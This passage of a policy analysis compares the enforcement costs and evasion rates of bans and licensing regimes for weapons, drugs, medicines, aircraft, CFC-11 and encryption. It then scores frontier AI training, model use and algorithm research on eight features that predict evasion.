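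The FDA sent warning letters to more than 50 companies in September 2025 over how they advertised these products. In February 2026 the online clinic Hims & Hers announced a compounded semaglutide pill for $49 a month. It withdrew the pill within days, after the FDA threatened to restrict the ingredients and the health department referred the company to the Justice Department. Novo also sued, then dropped the case in March when Hims agreed to sell Novo's branded drugs. Novo had estimated early in the year that as many as 1.5 million Americans were using compounded versions, though it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large.

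Lower prices for the approved drugs probably did as much as the warnings to bring customers back. Novo cut the cash price of Wegovy to $499 a month in March 2025 and to $349 that November. Compounders had attracted buyers by being cheaper and easier to deal with, and each cut reduced that advantage without requiring any inspections.

### Who pays, who notices and what they can lose

| | Airliners | Small drones | Medicines |
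|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the regulator's money | Taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel | The same taxes, plus a $5 owner's fee | Company fees (73%) |
| Who usually finds a violation | Crews, mechanics and accident investigators | Pilots and airport staff | Laboratories, doctors, employees and rival companies |
| What a licensed violator can lose | Production rights, delegated powers or an operator certificate | A pilot certificate | A drug's approval or a factory's access to the market |
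| What an unlicensed violator can lose | An aircraft, money and liberty | A cheap drone and a fine | Stock and a website, if police can reach the seller |

Failures are much easier to detect in aviation than in medicine because a crash is public and investigators almost always look for its cause. They recover flight data and maintenance records, and other airlines can fix the same fault before it causes another crash. A weak antibiotic may only leave a patient ill, and the doctor may blame the disease. Makers of branded drugs detect some fakes themselves. In April 2025 Novo told the FDA that several hundred counterfeit Ozempic pens had entered the American supply chain, and the agency seized some of them within a week. Nobody has the same commercial reason to test a cheap generic antibiotic in a rural clinic.

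Established companies have a lot to lose if their licences are revoked. Merck's cancer drug pembrolizumab earned about $25 billion in 2024, and Boeing could not sell airliners without its certificates. But revoking these licences can be as impractical as taking a television station off the air, and the FAA left Boeing's production certificate in place.

The FDA had a similar problem with Intas, an Indian company that made about half of America's cisplatin, an essential cancer drug. In late 2022, its inspectors found bags of torn quality records at an Intas factory and learned that an employee had poured acid on some of them. Intas stopped production, and American hospitals soon had to ration cisplatin. The FDA then allowed imports of an unapproved Chinese version. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on foreign factories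 since 2013, usually to prevent shortages. A second supplier for each essential drug would make those bans much easier to enforce, but buyers would have to pay for capacity they might not need in a normal year.

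## Have bans cost more to enforce than licences?

Neither bans nor licensing regimes have been consistently cheaper to enforce. Among the regimes with a known budget, the cheapest is the ban on biological weapons and the most expensive is the American ban on drugs, with every licensing regime in between.

The table collects the public spending described so far and adds one more licensing regime. American doctors, pharmacies and manufacturers need a federal registration to handle controlled medicines such as morphine, and their fees pay for the system. Its budget and number of registrants come from the Drug Enforcement Administration's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. An empty cell means no figure is sound enough to use.

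| Regime and year | Public spending a year | Share from fees | Regulated parties | Spending per party | Known evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bans** | | | | | |
| Biological weapons, treaty (2024) | $2.1 million | None | 189 states | $11,000 | Soviet and Iraqi programmes; Russia and North Korea accused |
| Chemical weapons, treaty (2026) | €82.9 million | None | More than 190 states | About €430,000 | Syria; Russia accused |
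| Human cloning, worldwide | | | | | No confirmed birth |
| Alcohol, US federal (late 1920s) | About $26 million | | Whole population | $4 in today's money | Drinking at 60–70% of its earlier level |
| Drugs, US federal (2025 request) | $19.8 billion | | Whole population | $58 | Buyers spent nearly $150 billion (2016) |
| **Licences and inspection** | | | | | |
| Controlled medicines, US (2026) | $631.5 million | 100% | 2.2 million registrants | About $290 | |
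| Nuclear materials and reactors, US (2026) | $971.5 million | 84% | About 2,100 licensees | About $460,000 | Undercover buyers obtained radioactive sources |
| Nuclear safeguards, international (2025) | About €150 million | None | 191 states | About €790,000 | Secret work in at least five states |
| Aircraft, US (2026) | $1.80 billion | Under 1% | 308,793 aircraft | $5,800 | Forged papers for 60,000 engine parts |
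| Medicines, US (2026) | $2.50 billion | 73% | About 4,800 factories | About $525,000 | |

The last column includes only what outsiders have found. The European Union noted with concern that, for 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency could not draw any conclusion about nuclear material Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

Whether bans have cost more to enforce than licences depends on the measure. Federal drug enforcement costs about eight times as much as the medicines regulator. But it costs only $58 per person bound by the ban, less than a doctor's registration, because the ban applies to everyone. The regimes can't be ranked by cost per party because the parties are too different. In one row they are states, and in another they are dentists.

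Subtracting fees changes the order again, leaving taxpayers to pay about $153 million of the nuclear regulator's budget and about $690 million of the medicines regulator's. Congress also protects some licence holders from fees. In 2026 taxpayers cover $13.7 million in fees for non-profit educational institutions and $10.4 million for small firms, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Applicants spend much more on compliance than on fees. Researchers estimated that 38 of the medicines approved in 2019 cost an average of $1.31 billion each to develop, including failures and the cost of capital, or about $50 billion in total. If regulation caused just over a third of that, licensing medicines would cost as much as federal drug enforcement. But Miron estimates that drug enforcement at all levels of government costs $47 billion a year, and regulation would have to account for about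 nine-tenths of the $50 billion to match that. Nobody knows the true share, so we can't say which regime costs more overall.

The budgets also pay for different things. The nuclear regulator will collect $10.6 million in annual fees from fuel plants for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, about 1% of its total budget. Most of the rest is for preventing accidents. The White House says about $5 billion of the 2025 drug-control budget request was for federal prisons and courts. Even a police budget can include work other than drug enforcement. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the Drug Enforcement Administration spent more than 660,000 working hours on immigration enforcement, equivalent to nearly 300 of its roughly 10,000 staff working full-time.

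### Easy bans and hard ones

Comparing the total costs of bans and licences can mislead, because governments do not choose at random which technologies to ban. Suppose 100 people want one technology and a million want another, and policing costs $1,000 per interested person under any rule. If the government bans the first and licenses the second, the ban costs $100,000 and the licence $1 billion, although the choice of rule did not affect the cost per person. Human cloning, which few people want, similarly tends to make bans look cheap. Drugs make them look expensive, because governments have banned several that millions of people want.

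Some of the hardest bans are missing from the table because governments never adopted them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled nuclear technology and America would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which might have been the most expensive ban to verify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on this period and finds that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious controls politically possible, although most such proposals fail.

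Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reportedly said that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. The source is someone in an online discussion recalling Sandberg's research from memory, so the claim is safer to treat as a hypothesis than as a finding. It is also circular if the only evidence of low demand is the ban's success.

The examples in that discussion, chemical weapons, human cloning and CFCs (the ozone-destroying gases once common in refrigerators), only partly support the idea. Manufacturers wanted CFCs, but they could switch to substitutes. Nuclear weapons are a stronger counterexample, because dozens of states have considered building them and only nine have them today. Low demand makes a ban cheap to enforce, but some bans have held reasonably well without it.

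A government may also have less enforcing to do if it reduces demand for a weapon by making the weapon less useful. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

### Bans that nobody checks

The chemical weapons ban has inspectors and costs more than 40 times as much as the biological weapons ban, which has none. The cost of a ban therefore depends heavily on how hard its members look for violations. The chemical weapons figure is the better guide to what an effective ban would cost, though even those inspectors missed some of Syria's weapons.

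Licences can be cheap for the same reason. The Drug Enforcement Administration carried out 1,827 scheduled investigations in fiscal year 2025, one for every 1,200 registrants. It began a record 176 proceedings to suspend or revoke registrations. Most registrants are individual practitioners, and inspectors have good reason to concentrate on the manufacturers and distributors that handle large quantities. Even so, the low cost of $290 per registrant is a poor measure of how many obey the rules.

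### The harm that did not happen

Many commentators feared that biological weapons would become widespread. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events, gives the biological weapons treaty much of the credit for the fact that they did not. He may be right, but the weapons' low military value would have produced a similar result, and we cannot observe what would have happened without the treaty.

One way to judge a regime's budget is to calculate how much harm the regime would have to prevent to justify it. If a severe reactor accident costs $200 billion, close to the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the American nuclear regulator would cover its $971.5 million annual budget by preventing one such accident every 206 years across all the reactors it supervises. The biological weapons treaty would need to prevent one $200 billion epidemic every 95,000 years. These figures show why a large budget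 can be a bargain when the possible harm is great enough, but they don't measure what either regime has actually prevented. The nuclear figure also leaves out what the industry spends on compliance and the value of reactors that nobody built.

### Do prohibitions last?

A ban that governments soon abandon may have been poor value even if it was cheap to enforce each year. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly argues that bans on technology rarely last. Kelly found about 40 cases in the past 1,000 years in which a nation, culture or religious group had prohibited a technology. A few of these bans lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on large exploration ships, but recent ones were much shorter. Kelly concludes that a ban can only postpone a technology, because the technology will thrive elsewhere and eventually return.

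Kelly's chart cannot show that bans are getting shorter, because it includes only those that have ended. On a chart drawn in 2006, a ban from 1996 could appear only if it had lasted ten years or less, while one from 1706 could have lasted 300. Recent bans would look shorter even if the typical length of a ban had not changed. The chart excludes long bans still in force, such as the 51-year-old biological weapons treaty and the American ban on heroin, which dates from 1924.

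A ban can last a long time without succeeding, as the ban on heroin has. Kelly acknowledges that it is much harder to judge whether bans worked while they were in force. His claim that bans only postpone a technology can't be disproved, because any surviving ban might end later. A 50-year delay could be well worth paying for, especially if it gives people time to find a safer alternative.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reads the history more hopefully in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, and nobody built the physicist Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because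 they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget the weapons that nobody built.

Maas's list has the opposite bias from Kelly's, because it collects cases of restraint without counting comparable technologies that went ahead. Few of the cases were bans, and Maas accepts that the motives are often hard to establish. Conflicts of interest among officials ended France's hovertrain project. Electric cars lost buyers to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, then returned, which fits Kelly's view better. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. That restraint cost nothing to enforce, but no government could rely on investors making the same mistake again.

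Kelly says that Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Maas says 250 years. Some historians doubt that Japan ever had a complete ban, because its rulers licensed gunsmiths, and farmers kept guns to drive animals from their crops. If they are right, Japan's policy was closer to a licensing regime than a ban.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that existing institutions have held back several technologies for about 50 years without the worldwide police state that some writers say would be needed to stop AI development indefinitely. It also argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing others from copying it, because most innovation in a field happens in a few places. During the pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective.

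The article's main example is American nuclear power, which the government licensed rather than banned. AI Impacts blames the regulator for making new plants uneconomical and describes a gap from 1978 to 2023, measured from the start of construction at one plant to the completion of another. Construction of the second plant began in 2013, so the gap between construction starts was 35 years. Slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged American utilities, and France and China kept building reactors. The American case is good evidence that a licensing regime can help to stop a domestic industry, but weaker evidence that it can stop a technology worldwide.

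Some of the other examples have become less convincing since AI Impacts published them in 2023. It said that opposition had prevented even research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), but Britain's research agency ARIA has since funded small outdoor experiments. It also counted human embryo editing among the technologies that regulation had restrained, and companies are now working on it. AI Impacts acknowledges that the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, and that little can be learned from 50 years of evidence about whether a ban could last 1,000 years.

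Restraint can last for decades, but these histories rarely show that enforcement was the reason. Cost, politics and lack of interest were often major reasons for it. Maas also warns that AI lacks some of the conditions that helped restraint in the past, such as a long period of development without a profitable product.

### The same technology under a ban and a licence

Comparing a ban and a licence for the same product avoids much of the distortion caused by differences in demand between products. When the United States repealed alcohol prohibition, the federal government gained far more in taxes than it had been spending on enforcement. It began collecting this revenue immediately, before the extra harm from drinking appeared.

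For cannabis, the enforcement savings from licensing depend on how well licensed sellers compete with illegal ones. They compete less well in California than in Canada, and California still has to police a large illegal industry alongside its legal one.

Controlled medicines allow a comparison of ban and licence costs at a single point in time. Federal drug enforcement costs about 30 times as much as the registration system for medical suppliers. Pharmacists are easier to police than traffickers, who hide, because they have known addresses and careers to lose. But the licensed trade has also caused serious harm, most obviously through the misuse of prescription painkillers such as OxyContin. In November 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration announced a conviction over a $100 million scheme in which the online health company Done Health illegally distributed the stimulant Adderall. The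 ban on unregistered sales also keeps the registration system's costs down, because the police pay to pursue unregistered sellers.

Most of this evidence comes from alcohol and drugs, which already had millions of customers when governments changed the rules. It is much less helpful for a technology that few people have used yet, because a licence could create demand that an early ban would have prevented.

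## Which features predicted evasion?

Evasion varied far more between technologies than between bans and licences. Across the six cases, violations were widespread only where breaking the rule paid well and a great many people could do it. Other features, such as how closely forbidden work resembles lawful work, seem to have affected whether outsiders noticed violations more than how many people attempted them.

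### Eight candidate features

Private gain is what a violator gets from breaking the rule, minus what they spend on hiding it. The larger the gain, the heavier or more certain the penalty must be to offset it. Lawful substitutes reduce the gain, especially when they are cheap, because people have less reason to risk a penalty if they can get something nearly as good legally.

A scarce input that inspectors can see or count lets the state watch a few suppliers instead of every user. At least one violation is more likely when more people, firms or states have the skill and money to commit it. If each of 10 capable actors has a 1% chance of violating in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 1,000 actors, it is nearly 100%.

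When violations are hard to distinguish from permitted activity, an inspector can see one without recognising it. A violator may lose a licence, a career, money or liberty, while a state may lose trade or its safety from attack. The threat of these losses deters evasion only if detection is reasonably likely and the authority is willing to impose them.

Violators with access to permissive countries can move the work, or buy the product, where nobody enforces the rule, which helps them most when the product is easy to ship. Finally, some things copy themselves or cost almost nothing to copy. Police can end a violation by recovering a stolen kilogram of uranium, but deleting one copy of a file leaves all the others in use.

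### Scores for the six cases

In the tables below, "High" means that the feature strongly favoured evasion. The scores are judgements based on the case histories.

| Feature favouring evasion | Biological weapons | Human cloning | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large private gain | Low: most governments had better weapons | Low: few people want a clone | High: the ban multiplies the selling price |
| Few lawful substitutes | Low: other weapons work better | Low: IVF and donated eggs | Medium: alcohol or treatment satisfies some users |
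| No scarce, visible input | High: ordinary cultures and fermenters | Medium: eggs are scarce, but clinics hold them lawfully | High: chemists replace controlled ingredients |
| Many capable actors | Medium: many states, few private groups | Low: a few expert teams | High: growers, chemists and dealers in most countries |
| Hard to distinguish | High: a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant | Medium: it looks like IVF until someone tests the DNA | Low: a chemical test identifies most drugs |
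| Little to lose | High: a veto protects the most powerful states | Low: doctors risk their careers | Medium: long sentences, but few convictions |
| Permissive countries | High: a government can cheat on its own territory | High: many places have no ban | High: production moves to weakly policed areas |
| Easily copied | High: bacteria multiply | Medium: the method is public, but the skill is rare | Medium: recipes spread, but each dose takes work |

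| Feature favouring evasion | Nuclear materials | Airliners | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large private gain | Medium: large for a few states, small for most licence holders | Medium: shortcuts save money, but a secret airliner would earn nothing | High: cheap fakes sell at high prices |
| Few lawful substitutes | Medium: an ally's protection can replace a bomb | Low: airlines can buy certified aircraft | Medium: approved drugs may be scarce or expensive |
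| No scarce, visible input | Low: enriched uranium or plutonium | Low: engines from a few makers | High: common ingredients and packaging |
| Many capable actors | Low: a few dozen states | Low: a handful of manufacturers | High: thousands of factories and websites |
| Hard to distinguish | Medium: one plant can make fuel or bomb material, but samples show which | Low: an airliner cannot fly unnoticed | High: many fakes need a laboratory test |
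| Little to lose | Low: firms risk their licences, and states risk sanctions or attack | Low: the right to sell or fly | Medium: factories risk their approval, online sellers only a website |
| Permissive countries | Medium: the Khan network used countries with weak export controls | Low: destination countries check too | High: sellers operate from abroad |
| Easily copied | Low: nobody can copy uranium | Low: each aircraft needs a factory | Medium: packaging is easy to copy, but each batch takes work |

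The airliner scores are for unlicensed building and flying. A licensed manufacturer that hides a design change, as Boeing did, is much harder to spot. Small drones would score far worse than airliners because they are cheap and hundreds of thousands of people own them.

Evasion was widespread for drugs and medicines, rare but serious for biological weapons and nuclear materials, and rarest for cloning and airliners. Only two features, private gain and the number of capable actors, score High for drugs and medicines but for nothing else. The lack of a scarce input scores High for those two and for biological weapons.

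The existence of permissive countries doesn't predict evasion. Human cloning scores High on that feature, yet nobody has confirmed a birth. How easily a banned item can be told apart from lawful ones doesn't predict evasion either. A laboratory can easily identify heroin, but dealers hide it rather than disguise it as something lawful. Self-replication is also a poor predictor, since the biological weapons ban has had few violators even though pathogens multiply on their own.

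Gain and ability work more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added, because a person who has nothing to gain from a violation will not commit it, however easy it is. Adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake. If Low counts as 0, Medium as 1 and High as 2, biological weapons and drugs both total 11, although only two states are proven to have violated the biological weapons ban and hundreds of millions of people have violated the ban on drugs.

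The remaining features matter more after someone has decided to cheat. Inspectors soon found that North Korea's plutonium figures were false, while the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for years. But Iraq and Iran also hid enrichment work for years, so a scarce input helps inspectors most when they already know where to look for it.

### Why states refuse inspection

The chance of catching a violator also depends on how much inspection a government will accept. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why states keep arming when an agreement to arm less would save them all money. Fear of cheating is only part of the reason, because a state could prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspectors. But they argue that inspectors inevitably see other things too, so someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

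In their model, a state that has promised not to arm weighs the reward for keeping its promise against the gain from secretly breaking it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, it keeps the promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here k is the cost of one secret attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is the gain from success. τ is the probability that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the largest reward it can offer for compliance, which it withdraws once it discovers cheating.

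Suppose an attempt costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and would bring a gain of 100, and the reward is worth 20. The right-hand side is then 9, and monitoring has to catch at least 39% of unfinished attempts. If the gain rises to 150, monitoring has to catch 67%. Now suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than half of attempts would also reveal so much that the other side would prefer to attack. An agreement is then possible when the gain is 100 but not when it is 150. If inspection revealed only cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the cheating, because the inspected state could allow more inspection.

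Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars and the American-Soviet arms race. In Iraq, the office that concealed weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, the presidential palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had.

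Between the wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows a way around the problem. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. The final treaty gave inspectors access to one missile factory on each side, where they used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles.

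This research explains missing agreements better than broken ones. Coe and Vaynman chose their settings for variety, not at random. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they involve only a few negotiations. The argument does fit the American refusal in 2001 to let inspectors into biodefence laboratories and drug companies. It is weaker within a country, where a government can inspect a company without its consent.

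### Technologies that look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine 24 weapon technologies as 29 cases, because some technologies changed enough over time to count more than once. For each case, they ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how "integrated" the technology is, meaning how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

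| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft: many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology: some agreements, often with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

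Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The nuclear treaty was more successful because power stations are mostly separate from other military and industrial sites. West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but did not worry that they would learn much about the army.

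The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale. Vaynman and Volpe mainly measure whether states reach an agreement and how they verify compliance, not whether they comply. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence about which rules governments will sign than about which they will keep.

Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they explain the same success differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile numbers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which had moved into underground silos and no longer resembled the rockets used for space launches. Both changes happened within a few years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. In her latest book, Vaynman argues that leadership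 changes and social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### Why some weapons bans last

Scharre and Lamberth look at whether states restrain themselves after making a rule, a question closer to evasion. They summarize 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They sort the causes of success into desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its horror, and feasibility. A rule is more feasible when it is clear, when states can obey it and check on each other, and when few states have to agree.

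Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans usually outlast rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on how submarines could attack merchant ships collapsed in wartime, as did the ban on bombing undefended cities. Landmines have been subject to both kinds of rule. They judge a 1980 agreement on how armies could use mines unsuccessful, and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines generally successful. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty, so its members were mostly states that found mines easier to give up. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that the ban had held in large part because its members had little to gain from mines.

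Fear of retaliation seems to matter more than legal penalties. When they adopted the 1925 ban on using poison gas, several major powers declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against countries that could respond with gas of their own. Syria's government later used it on people who could not retaliate.

Export controls on nuclear technology have held up better than those on missiles and drones. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon; drones, by contrast, have spread quickly. This supports the view that controls are harder to evade when inputs are scarce and few actors can build the technology.

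However, their ratings are broad. They describe the biological weapons treaty as "generally successful, with some exceptions", though one of those exceptions was the Soviet weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people.

### The return of CFC-11

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, played no part in choosing the eight features, so it offers a fairer test of them. It gave developing countries until 2010 to stop producing CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2013 as in the previous decade. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

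Monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, helped to find the source by recording growing spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined these measurements with computer models of how the wind carries pollution, and found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, so a large part remained unexplained.

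Eighteen companies in 10 Chinese provinces admitted to undercover investigators that they used CFC-11, according to *Blowing it* (2018), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Sellers told the investigators that CFC-11 was cheaper and made better foam. According to Yang, the group attributed the timing to two policy changes. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began phasing out the main legal substitute in 2013, which pushed up the substitute's price. Many foam makers were also small firms that inspectors rarely visited.

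Chinese delegates called the accusations baseless in July 2018. By November, their government had acknowledged that its monitoring was "extremely weak" and had begun a crackdown. Officials inspected 1,172 firms in three months and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 per firm, according to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). They also destroyed three secret factories, one behind a seafood workshop. The Environmental Investigation Agency argued in *Illegal CFC-11 production* that earlier penalties had clearly been too small to deter widespread use.

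The government then turned to the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese plants produced. From June 2019 it kept inspectors at all 16 every day. It sent 320 people in seven two-week rounds, about 46 at a time, which is a small force for a national industry. Ten chemical companies set up a fund that offered informants up to 500,000 yuan.

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were back to their earlier level by 2019. The crackdown probably wasn't the only cause, because emissions of related chemicals had started to fall one to two years earlier than those of CFC-11. Illegal production may already have been shrinking when officials raided the first factories. Up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 remained in eastern China, mostly in foam that will leak for decades.

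Official case counts were almost no use as a warning. China Daily reported that China recorded 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, covering 84 tonnes. The atmospheric estimate implies about 28,000 tonnes of extra emissions in 2014–2017 alone.

Some lawful production could still hide illegal production, because the treaty lets companies make carbon tetrachloride and CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still released about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, but this does not show that anyone had resumed making CFC-11.

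### Strong encryption

From the 1950s, the United States classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a government licence. This was manageable while the main users were armies and embassies. In the 1970s researchers published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and by the 1990s banks, online shops and ordinary computer users wanted them.

Licensing officials readily approved only weak versions for export. American companies typically sold software with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

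Strong encryption spread despite US export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies were soon on computers abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's code in a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

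The government tried a compromise in 1993, a chip with strong encryption and a spare key for the police, but few people wanted to buy it. Courts added to the pressure when a federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code was a form of speech and an appeals court agreed in a separate case in 2000. In January 2000 the government dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption but kept some reporting duties and bans on sales to certain countries.

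Evasion was only one reason for the retreat. Software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals and lobbied hard against the rules. Those companies also complied more than anyone else, because a large firm could not risk prosecution. Millions of people abroad used the weak encryption because it came with their browsers. The weakness outlived the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

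| Feature favouring evasion | CFC-11 in China | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Large private gain | Medium: cheaper foam | High: privacy and secure payments |
| Few lawful substitutes | Medium: available, but more expensive after 2013 | High: the export versions were easy to break |
| No scarce, visible input | Low: 16 plants made the raw material | High: an ordinary computer was enough |
| Many capable actors | High: many small foam makers | High: anyone with an internet connection |
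| Hard to distinguish | Medium: inspectors need a detector | High: a file is the same at home and abroad |
| Little to lose | High: small fines | Medium: companies feared prosecution, anonymous users did not |
| Permissive countries | Low: every country had joined the treaty | High: American law did not bind foreign programmers |
| Easily copied | Low: each tonne needs a factory | High: perfect copies cost nothing |

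Both results fit the pattern. CFC-11 returned when the gain from using it rose, and officials could suppress it again through its raw material. Encryption scores High on seven of the eight features, and the government largely gave up. The CFC-11 case also suggests that the list should include whether a violation leaves a trace that others can detect from a distance, since scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure the air without China's permission.

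### How much weight the scores can bear

With eight features and only six cases, a feature may match the outcomes by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each case scored High on a feature, the chance that only drugs and medicines would score High is 1 in 64. The chance of this happening for at least one of eight such features is about 12%. The true risk of a false match is higher because the cases were scored with their outcomes already known. People who didn't know the outcomes might score some cases differently, including CFC-11 and encryption.

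The features also tend to occur together. Something that is easy to copy usually has many capable users and no scarce input, so we can't tell from the encryption case which of these did most to defeat licensing. Episodes in which one feature changed and the others stayed much the same are better evidence. For example, when the supply of methamphetamine ingredients was disrupted in 1995, hospital admissions fell while demand for the drug and the penalties for making it barely changed.

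## Which of these features does frontier AI have?

In frontier AI, training a new model, running an existing one and researching the algorithms used for both score very differently on the eight features. Training resembles producing nuclear material, since few organisations can do it and they all need equipment from a handful of suppliers. Running a released model is closer to using strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to contain with export licences. Algorithm research lies between the two and is becoming harder to control.

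| Feature favouring evasion | Training a new frontier model | Running an existing model | Research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large private gain | High: commercial and military advantage | High: useful at once and cheap to hide | Medium: worth most to those who can train on it |
| Few lawful substitutes | High: an older model loses customers | Medium: licensed models do most jobs | Medium: safety and applied research could stay lawful |
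| No scarce, visible input | Low: huge data centres and chips from a few makers | Medium: large models need several chips, small ones a laptop | High: many advances needed fewer than eight chips |
| Many capable actors | Low: about ten companies | High: anyone who can download a file | Medium: tens of thousands of specialists |
| Hard to distinguish | Medium: the site is visible, but its work is not | High: a private machine sends out no signal | High: it looks like ordinary machine learning |
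| Little to lose | Medium: firms risk their chip supply, powerful states risk little | High: users can stay anonymous | Medium: researchers risk careers and perhaps prison |
| Permissive countries | Medium: American law does not bind China, but few other countries have the chips | High: downloads cross borders | High: papers and people cross borders |
| Easily copied | Medium: rivals can train on its outputs | High: perfect copies cost almost nothing | High: an idea needs no factory |

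These scores are also judgements, and they apply to a rule that forbids the activity without a licence. In the historical cases, evasion was widespread only where private gain and the number of capable actors both scored High. Of the three AI activities, only running an existing model scores High on both.

### Gains and lawful alternatives

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that leading in AI gives a country advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and logistics. Therefore, a state that accepts limits while its rivals do not gives up security as well as income. Koonin expects states to break agreements once compliance becomes expensive. Buyers in China have already paid high prices for computing power. In one alleged deal listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), about 2,000 smuggled Nvidia chips with a manufacturer's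 price of $50 million sold for $103 million.

A company that could not train new models could still sell its old ones, but it would lose customers to any rival that kept improving its models. Most users would have better alternatives to a forbidden model, because licensed models would do most of what they wanted. Running a forbidden model still scores High for gain because hiding it is so easy that even a small advantage could be worth having.

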